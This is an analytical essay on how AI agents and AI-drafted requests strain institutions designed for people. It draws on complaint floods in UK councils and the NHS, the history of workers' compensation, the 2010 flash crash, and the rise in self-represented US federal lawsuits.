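# The transition period in which AI agents act within institutions built for people

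## Four assumptions that institutions make about the people they deal with

Courts, public agencies, elections, identity checks and employment systems run on rules written for people. AI agents now operate inside all of them, and most of the rules have not changed. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that can take actions such as browsing, filing or buying with some independence. The transition is the period in which capable agents act at scale while the rules still assume that whoever is acting is human.

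The *Local Authority Social Services and National Health Service Complaints (England) Regulations 2009*, which cover complaints about hospitals and councils' care services, are an ordinary example of such a rule. Regulation 5 lets a person complain if they have received services, or if a decision by the body complained about affects them or is likely to. A representative may complain for someone who has died, for a child, for someone who lacks the capacity to complain, or at the complainant's request, and the representative must also be "a person". The complainant can complain orally, in writing or electronically, and the body has three working days to acknowledge the complaint. It must then investigate properly, respond in good time and explain the outcome. In a council or NHS body, the chief executive is responsible for all this.

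The guidance for staff makes the same assumption about the writer. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Identifying complaint* suggests that staff unsure whether a message is a complaint should ask the person if they are unhappy and would like a response. Staff must also offer to discuss how they will handle the complaint and how long it is likely to take.

The Regulations don't limit the length of a complaint. The drafters had little reason to consider a limit, because a long letter used to take an evening to write. In June 2026 Pulse, a trade magazine for family doctors, reported that practices were receiving AI-written complaint letters of seven pages and more, which patients can produce in seconds. Dr Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, described 25-page legal letters citing arguments that may not exist. Someone at the practice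 has to read a seven-page complaint, and the practice has to acknowledge it within the same three days as a handwritten note.

Wales, which has its own complaints rules, has similar reports. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a wave of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council that is "only growing". *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that social services in Rhondda Cynon Taf noticed more complaints that likely involved AI. Both reports rely on staff impressions, which are good evidence of extra work but weaker evidence of how many letters AI wrote.

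### Institutions, agents, principals and lag

Here, an institution is any body or standing procedure that takes in people's requests, votes, payments or work and gives them official effect. Small claims courts and payroll systems are both examples.

"Agent" is harder to define because the systems called agents vary so much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, sort them by four properties, each a matter of degree. Autonomy is how far a system acts without someone directing it. Efficacy is its ability to act directly on its surroundings, so a program that can submit a form has more efficacy than one that can only suggest wording. Goal complexity is its ability to break a large aim into steps and carry them out over a long period. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it works. A driverless taxi has a lot of autonomy but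 very little generality, while the ChatGPT of 2022 could discuss almost any topic but had very little efficacy. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses the same four properties to discuss agents in government work.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a patient who asks for a complaint letter or a company that sets an agent to buying stock. In economics, the term describes anyone who delegates a task to someone else and cannot watch every step. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies it to the developer who trains a system. It compares the goals a developer sets in training to a contract, which can never cover every contingency, and concludes that developers cannot be sure what the finished system is optimising for. A user's instructions leave similar gaps. When an agent fills one with a choice its principal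 never considered, someone has to decide which person or organisation the act legally belongs to, a question known as attribution.

Institutional lag is the delay between a change in technology and the changes in rules and organisations that it calls for. The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds, so laws and customs that suited the old material conditions persist under new ones that they fit badly. He tested the idea on the slow arrival of workers' compensation for factory accidents in the United States.

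### Effort, identity, responsibility, livelihood

Agents strain four assumptions in particular. The easiest to see is that making a request takes effort, which holds down volume without anyone having to set a limit. In the simplest economic model, a person submits a request when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of submitting it. Suppose a refund is worth £40 and the chance of getting it is one in four, so the expected benefit is £10. Someone who values the evening it would take to fill in the forms at £30 will not apply. If a chatbot cuts the work to a few minutes, the same person applies, although the claim is no stronger. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, accept that individuals often depart from this model because of stigma or reluctance, but they think it describes whole populations fairly well. The effect does not depend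 on AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%.

Friction is anything that makes a request harder to submit, such as a fee, a form or a visit in person. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that modern states run on processes that are difficult to use, "often deliberately so", and that the officials who design legal and regulatory routes expect only a small share of the people who could use them to do so. When that expectation fails, the result can be flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of requests, made possible by AI, that strains the body receiving them. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, on Schneier on Security, gives the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. As far as the editors could tell, many submitters had pasted the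 magazine's guidelines into a chatbot. The article also argues that rich people could always hire someone to write for them, and that AI extends that help to everyone else. Effort was never a good test of merit, because it kept out people with good claims who wrote badly or were working in a second language, as well as frivolous requests.

Identity is the assumption that one person is behind each account, letter or ballot. When a legislator's staff count letters on a bill, they are trying to count constituents, so the count means little unless each letter comes from a different one. Lobbyists passed off batches of letters as individual opinions long before AI, but they needed either many writers or a template that a clerk could spot. A language model can write a thousand different letters for very little money. A real constituent who uses the same model to tidy up one letter does not distort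 the count.

Institutions assume that every act has someone who intended it and whom a court or regulator can hold responsible. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the UK's information rights regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that a public authority may consider refusing a requester who uses AI to send requests "intended only to disrupt your work". That covers a campaigner who wants to overwhelm the office. But if a resident tells an agent to find out everything about a planning decision, and the agent sends forty overlapping requests, nobody intended any disruption. The authority could still refuse the requests because they are too burdensome, which would deal with the workload but would not settle whether the resident should answer for what the agent did. Responsibility is clearer when the government uses the technology. New Zealand's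 Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, says in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) that ministers and agencies remain accountable for their decisions on information requests whatever technology they use.

The last assumption, livelihood, is that people do the work and earn wages the state can tax. A council that employs a complaints officer deducts income tax and National Insurance from the salary and also pays an employer's contribution. If software drafts the replies instead, there is no salary to tax. The complaints procedure can still work, but the public budget that pays for it relies on taxed wages. The evidence from public offices is thin so far. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases of possible flooding. Governments responded with AI tools in 21 of them, but the great majority of those tools handle a single step of the process. The cases show that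 tasks are moving to software, but not whether jobs are going with them.

### What agents can do, and how many people use AI

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Hadfield and Koh count Operator and Codex, a programming agent released that May, among the starting points of the current wave of agents. The agents available in December 2026 are considerably more capable, and forecasters disagree about how much more capable agents will become and how soon.

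In a paper for a conference in October 2026, Schmitz and colleagues match each burden that government places on applicants to something an agent can do. Agents can put complex rules into plain language, check a person's circumstances against the conditions for a benefit, navigate a confusing portal, gather and attach supporting documents, and reply by each deadline. They can also follow up with a slow office by email and synthetic voice. The applicant is left mostly with the steps that have to happen in person. An agent that combines these steps could carry a claim from the first search to the appeal, with its principal approving the result or perhaps not looking at it.

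AI use is already widespread, although the available figures mostly measure chatbots. Freedman reports that 63% of the British population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. He compares this with the 9% of households that had internet access five years after the public launch of the World Wide Web. The comparison is loose, since trying a free service once is easier than connecting a house, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. Little of this use involves official business. Schmitz and colleagues cite a classification in which about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government.

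AI use looks much more common to the institutions that receive the results. One in six people with a legal problem turns to AI for advice, according to *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, from the British law reform charity JUSTICE. Marc Harris, chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, wrote in March that AI appeared to have generated or heavily assisted up to a third of a sample of recent complaints. Some of these complaints took caseworkers significant time to verify, which delayed outcomes for everyone, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*.

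### Writing with AI and acting alone

Most of what officials report concerns people who use AI only to write. This strains the assumption about effort but leaves the others mostly intact, because there is still one named person who decided to complain. An agent that finds the grievance, files the complaint and answers the follow-up questions also strains the assumptions about identity and responsibility.

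The evidence for these two situations is very uneven. Schmitz and colleagues identified 2,288 candidate services across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was some sign that demand had changed, and an official or credible outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87% of them, the mechanism was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. More advanced use, such as agents navigating websites on their own, was "not yet evident". The phrase "agentic flooding" can mislead, because the paper's definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

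Agents may be filing forms undetected, so the missing cases don't prove that they are filing nothing. A rambling 20-page letter with invented case law is easy to recognize as machine-written, but when an agent completes a form made of short boxes and drop-down menus, the record looks just like a person's. The only trace is a rise in the number of filings, which could have many other causes. Schmitz and colleagues raise this as a possible bias in their sample, alongside the simpler explanation that text generation is the more mature technology.

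Even good figures are hard to interpret on their own. JUSTICE notes that County Court claims in England and Wales rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025, and that ChatGPT was released in November 2022. But the starting quarter was relatively low, and some of the series that Schmitz and colleagues plot for other services began rising before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim about AI, and the court figures cannot support one either.

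British information law already distinguishes, up to a point, between a person who uses AI to draft a request and a bot that makes requests on its own. The ICO treats a request drafted with AI, even one generated whole from a prompt, like a request made with any other technology. If it meets the requirements of section 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, which include the applicant's name and an address for correspondence, the authority must respond, even if the request misstates the law. For a bot that makes requests "without human involvement", the ICO refers authorities to its guidance on section 8, which it also recommends for requests under false names. Section 8 does not require proof of identity, so an official who has a name and a working email address may be unable to tell whether a person or a bot made the request. Many cases will also fall between the two. The ICO notes that some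 requesters use AI to read an authority's replies and write the answers, and these requesters may have read very little of the correspondence themselves.

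## Factory accidents and automated trading: two earlier cases of institutional lag

Institutional lag is easiest to measure once it is over. Factory machinery and automated trading each disrupted rules written for people, and both cases are old enough to show how long it took to fix the rules and who bore the harm in the meantime. Factory accidents were Ogburn's main example. Automated trading is closer to the present problem, because stock exchanges accepted orders from software long before language models existed.

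### Negligence law and machinery

Under the judge-made common law of Britain and the United States, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove that the employer's negligence, such as supplying a defective machine, had caused the injury. A worker who succeeded could in principle recover all lost wages and medical costs, plus something for pain and suffering. Judges assumed that some person's fault lay behind an accident and that a court could find out whose. That was often reasonable in a workshop with hand tools and a single master.

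Even a careless employer had three defences against an injured worker's claim. Contributory negligence defeated the claim if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident. Assumption of risk defeated it if the danger was normal for the job, or if the worker had known about an unusual danger and carried on. If a worker in Washington State reported that a machine had no guard, went back to it on the employer's orders and lost a hand, a court could find that he had accepted the risk. The fellow-servant rule protected the employer if a colleague had caused the accident. Under this rule, the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 1842 that a railway owed nothing to an engine driver who had lost a hand because another employee left a switch in the wrong position.

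As factories, mines and railways grew after about 1870, that last defence covered more and more cases. When hundreds of people depend on one another's work, a colleague's mistake contributes to many accidents, and the employer is rarely nearby.

Most claims never reached a judge. A final decision could take up to four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the defendant. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) brings together seven studies of men killed at work in the early 1900s. About 43% of the families received nothing from the employer. Including those families, the average payment was about 56% of one year's earnings. The share of families who received nothing was 22% in the Minnesota sample and 61% in the Illinois sample.

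These figures reflect a rule that made payment depend on blame, when often nobody was to blame or only a colleague was. They don't show that employers were cheating or that courts were misreading the law. In the accident data Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were at fault in fewer than half of cases, so applying the rules strictly would have left even more families with nothing.

To find out when the old law had stopped fitting, Ogburn estimated the number of industrial accidents in 1870, which nobody had counted. He applied a rate derived from 1913 figures, about one death a year per thousand men, to the 3.5 million men who worked in manufacturing, transport and trade in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths in a year, and about 100,000 injuries that kept a man off work for four weeks or longer. He estimated 300,000 deaths for the forty years to 1910. He concluded that the United States had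 needed a new law by sometime between 1850 and 1870 and got one around 1915, a lag of about half a century. The lag is 41 years if counted from 1870 to the first wave of lasting state laws in 1911.

### Reform from 1884 to 1948

A working alternative existed for most of that time. Germany's accident insurance law of 1884 paid injured workers regardless of fault, from funds that employers financed. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck supported it partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Britain followed in 1897 with an act that made employers in dangerous trades pay compensation directly. Maryland passed a law for miners in 1902 and Montana did in 1909, but courts struck down both.

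In 1909 the New York legislature set up a fourteen-person commission, which studied foreign laws and collected accident statistics. The commission called the existing system wasteful and uncertain. It also found that workers in dangerous trades could not, in practice, buy enough insurance, so serious accidents drove many families into poverty. The legislature responded in 1910 with an act, modeled on British law, that covered eight dangerous occupations. Employers in those trades had to pay for accidents caused by the inherent risks of the work, unless the worker was guilty of "serious and willful misconduct".

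New York's highest court struck the act down in March 1911. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co*, Judge Werner (1911) called it "plainly revolutionary". He praised the commission, agreed that reform was desirable, and accepted that legislators could abolish the fellow-servant rule and contributory negligence. But he held that they could not require an employer who had done nothing wrong to pay, because that took one person's property and gave it to another without due process of law. If the state could do this, he argued, it could also order a rich man to share his wealth with a poor neighbour. Werner thought that reformers should take their economic arguments to the voters, who could change the constitution. New York amended its constitution in 1913, and the legislature passed a second compensation law that December.

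Nine other states passed general workers' compensation laws in 1911, by Fishback's count, including Wisconsin, whose law is often credited as the first to last. Most states let employers choose between the new system and the old one, so that their laws would not be struck down in court as New York's had been. The choice favoured the new system, since an employer who stayed with negligence law lost all three defences.

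The US Supreme Court settled the constitutional question in 1917. Jacob White, a night watchman at a railway construction site, had died on duty in September 1914, and his widow had won compensation under New York's second law. Justice Pitney, writing for the court, rejected the railway's appeal. He accepted the argument that an injury to a worker is a cost of doing business, like a broken machine. Werner had found that argument economically plausible but legally irrelevant. Pitney reasoned that someone had to bear the loss, and that the state could fairly put a moderate and definite share of it on the employer, who expected to profit from the work. He added that innkeepers and carriers had long been liable without fault, and that nobody has a right to keep a legal rule as it is. Workers also gave up the chance of full damages in exchange for a smaller sum that they could count on.

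By that year 32 states had compensation laws in force. Missouri's legislature passed one in 1919, but voters rejected versions in 1920, 1922 and 1924 before approving one in 1926. Lawyers who made their living from accident suits helped delay it. Mississippi, the last of the 48 states, passed its law in 1948.

### Why employers came to support the change

Employers seem to have been fairly content with negligence law in the nineteenth century. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, date the change to the first decade of the twentieth, when the system that had benefited employers became less predictable for them. The number of states with laws limiting employers' three defences in industries other than railways rose from seven in 1900 to 23 in 1911, and judges weakened the defences in some of the other states. Over the same period,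 non-railway accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490 a year, and premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance more than tripled after inflation. In Washington State, the premium for a new model plant with every safety device rose from 45 cents per $100 of payroll to $1.50.

A fixed schedule of payments now looked like a good deal to many employers, and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation laws in 1911. The American Federation of Labor, the main union body, had begun supporting them in 1909, after years of trying to abolish employers' legal defences and finding that many injured workers still received little. Insurers expected the laws to help them sell more policies, and they did sell more.

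Many employers tried to write a fixed schedule of accident compensation into their employment contracts. Courts refused to enforce agreements in which a worker gave up the right to sue before any accident had happened, and 28 states had statutes to the same effect. Judges and legislators feared that workers would sell the right too cheaply. The rule protected workers, but it also prevented the two sides from adopting a schedule by contract, so they had to go through the legislatures.

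Fishback and Kantor then checked this account against the order in which states acted, using a statistical model that estimates how each factor changed the chance of a state adopting a law in a given year. A law that restricted the employer's defences raised that chance by 7.9 percentage points. Union strength had the largest relative effect of any factor in the model, while the danger of a state's industries made little difference. Legislators evidently responded to organised workers and to what accidents were costing employers, rather than to the number of accidents.

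Across all types of accident, the new workers' compensation laws were between 1.7 and 4 times as generous as negligence law, according to Fishback and Kantor (2000) in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*. But employers recovered part of the cost by paying lower wages. Non-union coal miners lost enough in wages to cancel out the entire increase in expected benefits, while union miners lost much less. About 90% of the workforce had no union. Fishback and Kantor still think that most workers gained, because few had been able to buy decent accident insurance and many had relied on savings. That seems right to me on average, though it means that workers funded a good part of the reform through lower wages, after already bearing most of the losses from the delay.

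Witt's *The Accidental Republic* describes a less orderly process. In the fifty years after the Civil War, Americans tried many ways of coping with industrial accidents. Judges developed accident law, workers formed mutual insurance societies, and some large firms ran their own relief funds. Witt also connects compensation laws with scientific management, the movement in which engineers and managers took control of how workers did each task. A manager who decides how a job is done has weaker grounds for blaming the worker when it goes wrong. This fits well enough with the evidence on insurance costs, which explains why employers acted around 1910 rather than in 1890.

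### Objections to the idea of lag

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that Ogburn's idea was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, although critics attacked it as subjective. In the factory case, the subjectivity lies in Ogburn's starting date, which rests on a death rate borrowed from 1913 and on a judgement about how many deaths are too many. Someone who chose 1890 as the starting date would get a lag half as long from the same facts.

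His further assumption, that the old law had once suited its conditions because accidents were rare before machinery, is doubtful. *How factories were made safe* points out that mining, seafaring and tending furnaces were dangerous long before the factory. The law was not especially old either. The earliest American case on the fellow-servant rule dates from 1841, and Pitney remarked on how recent it was. Judges had responded to the railways quite promptly, and in the employers' favour. Describing the next seventy years as the law failing to keep up leaves out that it had already changed, and that some people were content with the result.

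The most common complaint is that Ogburn treats technology as the sole driver of social change. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory*, a textbook page, discusses his theory alongside technological determinism, the view that technology governs how a society is organised. A 1924 review with the same title as Ogburn's book, *Social Change*, praised the chapter on lag but objected that he wrote about culture as if it were separate from what people do. The dates give the critics some support. Britain industrialised before Germany but acted on factory accidents thirteen years after it, and within the United States the riskiness of a state's industries did not predict when it acted.

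Ogburn was more careful than this complaint implies. He allowed that customs and ideas can change first. He also saw that politics can delay change, because workers needed compensation laws but society as a whole had to pass them. He suspected that a country made up only of factory workers would have passed them sooner. His argument is weaker in assuming that there was a single adjustment, which the law was late in making. American railway workers still claim under negligence law, without the three defences, so there was more than one way to adapt.

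"Lag" is still a useful word for a delay, as long as the writer states when the delay is measured from and who was better off while it lasted. Both points matter a good deal for automated trading.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash and a full joint report on 30 September. The sequence below comes mainly from the full report.

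Share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The joint report did not name the seller, but Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identified it as Waddell & Reed. The group used a program instructed only to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When the same group had made a sale of this size before, it had used human traders as well as programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

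The instruction worked badly because volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2.41. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

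Stock exchanges had no such safeguard for individual shares. They had market-wide halts, introduced after the 1987 crash, but these required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and that late in the afternoon even a 10% fall would not have triggered one. As the selling spread from futures to shares, some high-frequency firms' programs stopped trading altogether, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. Exchange rules required market makers, the firms that stand ready to trade a given share, to quote prices at all times. Those that didn't want to trade met this requirement with token offers, such as to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000, which they expected no one to accept. A human broker would not have accepted them, but automated orders to sell at the best available price were matched with them, and shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades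 in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

Exchanges cancelled those trades. An investor whose automatic order had sold shares for half of what they were worth a few minutes earlier had to accept the loss, because it was below the 60% threshold. Most prices were back near their earlier level by 3 p.m.

As a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. The mutual fund group had broken no rule by selling quickly, and the high-frequency firms were free to stop trading. As in many factory accidents, lawful actions combined to cause the damage.

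### The regulators' response

On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for single stocks. Trading in an S&P 500 stock would stop for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The design was crude, and erroneous trades triggered the first pause, in the Washington Post Company's shares on 16 June. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the pauses with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average price.

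In November 2010 the SEC banned the token quotes and adopted the market access rule. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. The rule made brokers responsible for automatically checking every order before it went out, for example its size and the customer's credit limit.

The SEC also wanted a consolidated audit trail, a single database of every order in US shares and options that would link each one to the customer behind it. In 2010 investigators had to piece the day together from the separate records of many exchanges and firms, which is one reason the full report took almost five months. The SEC proposed the database that May, adopted a rule requiring it in 2012, and approved the exchanges' plan for building it in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and firms began to send in data only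 in June 2020.

### Why one delay was so much longer

The first repair came five weeks after the May 2010 crash, whereas the lag for factory accidents was roughly forty years. Part of the difference arises because the five weeks are counted from the crash, while Ogburn counted from the spread of machinery. The SEC had already proposed the market access rule in January 2010, four months before the crash. Automated trading had been spreading for at least a decade by then, so its lag would be ten years or more by Ogburn's method. That is still much shorter than forty years, and far less harm accumulated during it.

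Having national regulators probably saved the United States some years in responding to automated trading, but it cannot account for most of the difference. The stock market had two regulators, and either could change rules without waiting for Congress. Compensation laws had to pass in 48 states, where most legislatures met only every other year and courts could strike the laws down. But Britain, which industrialized earlier and had one Parliament whose acts no court could strike down, still did not pass its compensation law until 1897.

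Whether participants could be identified explains even less of the lag. In factory cases, everyone knew who the employer was and who had been injured. In trading, identification mattered because it gave the SEC someone to hold responsible. Every order reaches an exchange through a registered broker, and the market access rule places a duty on that broker. When a resident's AI agent emails a council, there is no equivalent of the broker.

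The state of the records mattered less for introducing circuit breakers than for establishing who had done what. The SEC could approve the circuit breakers without a complete account of the crash, and did so more than three months before the full report appeared. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, on 6 May and other days. The joint report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the fall.

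The factory case best supports the explanation that institutions change when powerful parties start to bear losses. Injured workers and their families bore the cost of accidents for decades, but the law changed within a few years after employers' own costs became large and unpredictable. The flash crash, by contrast, alarmed brokers, fund managers and listed companies on the afternoon it happened.

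None of these four explanations accounts for why the SEC needed five weeks for the circuit breakers and ten years for the audit trail, since the regulator, the firms and the crash were the same. The circuit breakers were cheap, could copy a device that futures exchanges already used, and left nobody noticeably worse off. The audit trail required thousands of firms to build new systems, and they argued for years about who should pay and how to protect customers' personal data. Workers' compensation laws also shifted a large cost, from workers to employers, but they passed quickly once employers expected to recover much of it by paying lower wages.

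## US civil courts and the rise in people suing without a lawyer

Unlike a stock exchange, which can pause trading when orders arrive too fast, a federal court has to take each case, assign it to a judge and bring it to some conclusion. For most of the courts' history, the difficulty of writing a lawsuit limited how many were filed.

### What it takes to sue alone

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff explains what the defendant did and what the court should do about it. A federal complaint must show why the dispute belongs in a federal court, name a legal theory and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. If it falls short, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case before either side has produced evidence. Most state courts only require a complaint to tell the other side what the dispute is about. Courts can waive the $405 federal filing fee for people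 who can't afford it, but they can't draft the complaint.

The right to sue without a lawyer, or "pro se", dates from the Judiciary Act of 1789. Judges must read pro se complaints generously and overlook technical defects, so a muddled one can take longer to handle than one written by a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, point out that federal courts cannot hire more judges to handle extra cases the way a magazine can hire editors to handle extra submissions. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990.

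A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model that choice in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while someone acting alone wins one time in five and spends $1,500 worth of their time on drafting. Acting alone is then the best choice only for claims worth between $7,500 and about $11,700. People with smaller claims should drop them, and people with larger claims should hire the lawyer. If a chatbot cuts the drafting work to $300, the range widens to between $1,500 and about $15,700. Courts then receive new lawsuits over claims worth less than $7,500, and plaintiffs with claims between about $11,700 and $15,700 sue without the lawyer they would otherwise have hired.

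### Two counts of federal lawsuits

Shah and Levy, both doctoral students, analyzed federal records of more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. They excluded prisoners' petitions and mass litigation, which follow different patterns. The self-represented share stayed at around 11% until 2023, then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers did not fall. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reported 29,323 self-represented cases for 2026 as of May, which points to another increase.

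Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Shah and Levy also sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where it had been common, such as civil rights (51% before AI) and foreclosure (31%), but barely changed where it had been rare, such as patents (3%) and product liability (4%). In a civil rights case, much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened, which a chatbot can help with. A patent case also involves expert witnesses and long procedural disputes. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the state's highest annual total from 2005 to 2022.

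*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and counts only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% after it, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Both studies use the same Federal Judicial Center database, so their agreement is little more than a check on the counting.

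A comparison of averages can mislead if a rise was already under way, so Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series, a method for judging whether an event changed a trend. It involves fitting a straight line to the quarters before the event, extending that line forward, and looking for a sudden jump away from it at the time of the event or a change in slope afterwards. Before ChatGPT's release, the line rose by only 0.08 percentage points a year. Cohen-Sasson found a jump of about one point at the release, too small to distinguish from chance, but the slope then steepened by 0.73 points every quarter. By the end of the period, the share was about eight points above the extended line. Allowing for the pandemic hardly changed the result.

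People slowly learning about a new tool would produce a gradual climb, but the method can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that began to grow around the same time.

Each case also generates more filings. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries from court dockets, which list everything that parties and judges file, to cases in the 54 federal districts (of 94) with complete records. In the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, entries per court rose 158%. Lawyers are filing more too, with entries in represented cases rising from 18.2 to 22.5. Even so, self-represented cases finish about as quickly as they did in 2015–2019. Courts are evidently handling many more filings in the same time, but the data can't be used to tell whether judges read them as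 carefully.

### Did AI bring the new plaintiffs to court?

Shah and Levy argue that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played a part, but they don't claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at once, which left no obvious comparison group without it.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objected that the original paper had overlooked older causes of self-representation. Federal filings had been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, when there were no chatbots. The federal government also cut back enforcement in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by October,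 and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost 70% of its lawyers. Individuals may have gone to court with complaints that the government used to pursue.

The debt argument fits the numbers badly because people sued by creditors are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hard times could still produce plaintiffs, such as homeowners suing a lender, but Georgetown Law didn't make that argument. The retreat from enforcement would explain a rise among plaintiffs and fits the jump in 2025. But it can't explain why the share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended almost four months before the new administration took office.

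Zhang and colleagues used prisoners, who mostly have no access to chatbots, as a partial substitute for the missing comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation among everyone else rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions by fiscal 2025, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for the earlier trend. This makes a courthouse-wide cause, such as a new filing system, less likely. The comparison does little to rule out debt or weaker enforcement, which mainly affect people outside prison. Most prisoners also represent themselves already, so their share had little room to rise.

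Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that nobody has shown whether AI is driving lawsuits that would not otherwise have come to court. He is right, and it may never be possible to show this, because researchers cannot observe the lawsuits that people decided against filing. The timing, the types of case and the spread across states still make AI the most plausible main cause of the rise, though any estimate of how much the other two causes added would be a guess.

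### Detecting AI in legal writing

If AI is behind the rise, the complaints should contain AI-written text. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers because it comes from an archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents.

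Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on three traits that researchers associate with AI prose: sentences of similar length, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that baseline. This left 13.9% of the complaints that people had written without a court's template. A stricter threshold lowered the figure to 10.3%, and a looser one raised it to 15.4%.

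Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes running one detector on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The detector flagged between 10% and 98% of them as AI-written, depending on its settings. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages, which gives a detector less evidence to work with, and companies may not have trained their detectors on legal documents.

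Georgetown Law had already raised a similar objection to Pangram. Shah and Levy's test partly answers it, because the detector, at their settings, flagged only one of 800 older complaints and so rarely mistook ordinary legal prose for AI. The test didn't measure how many AI-written complaints the detector missed.

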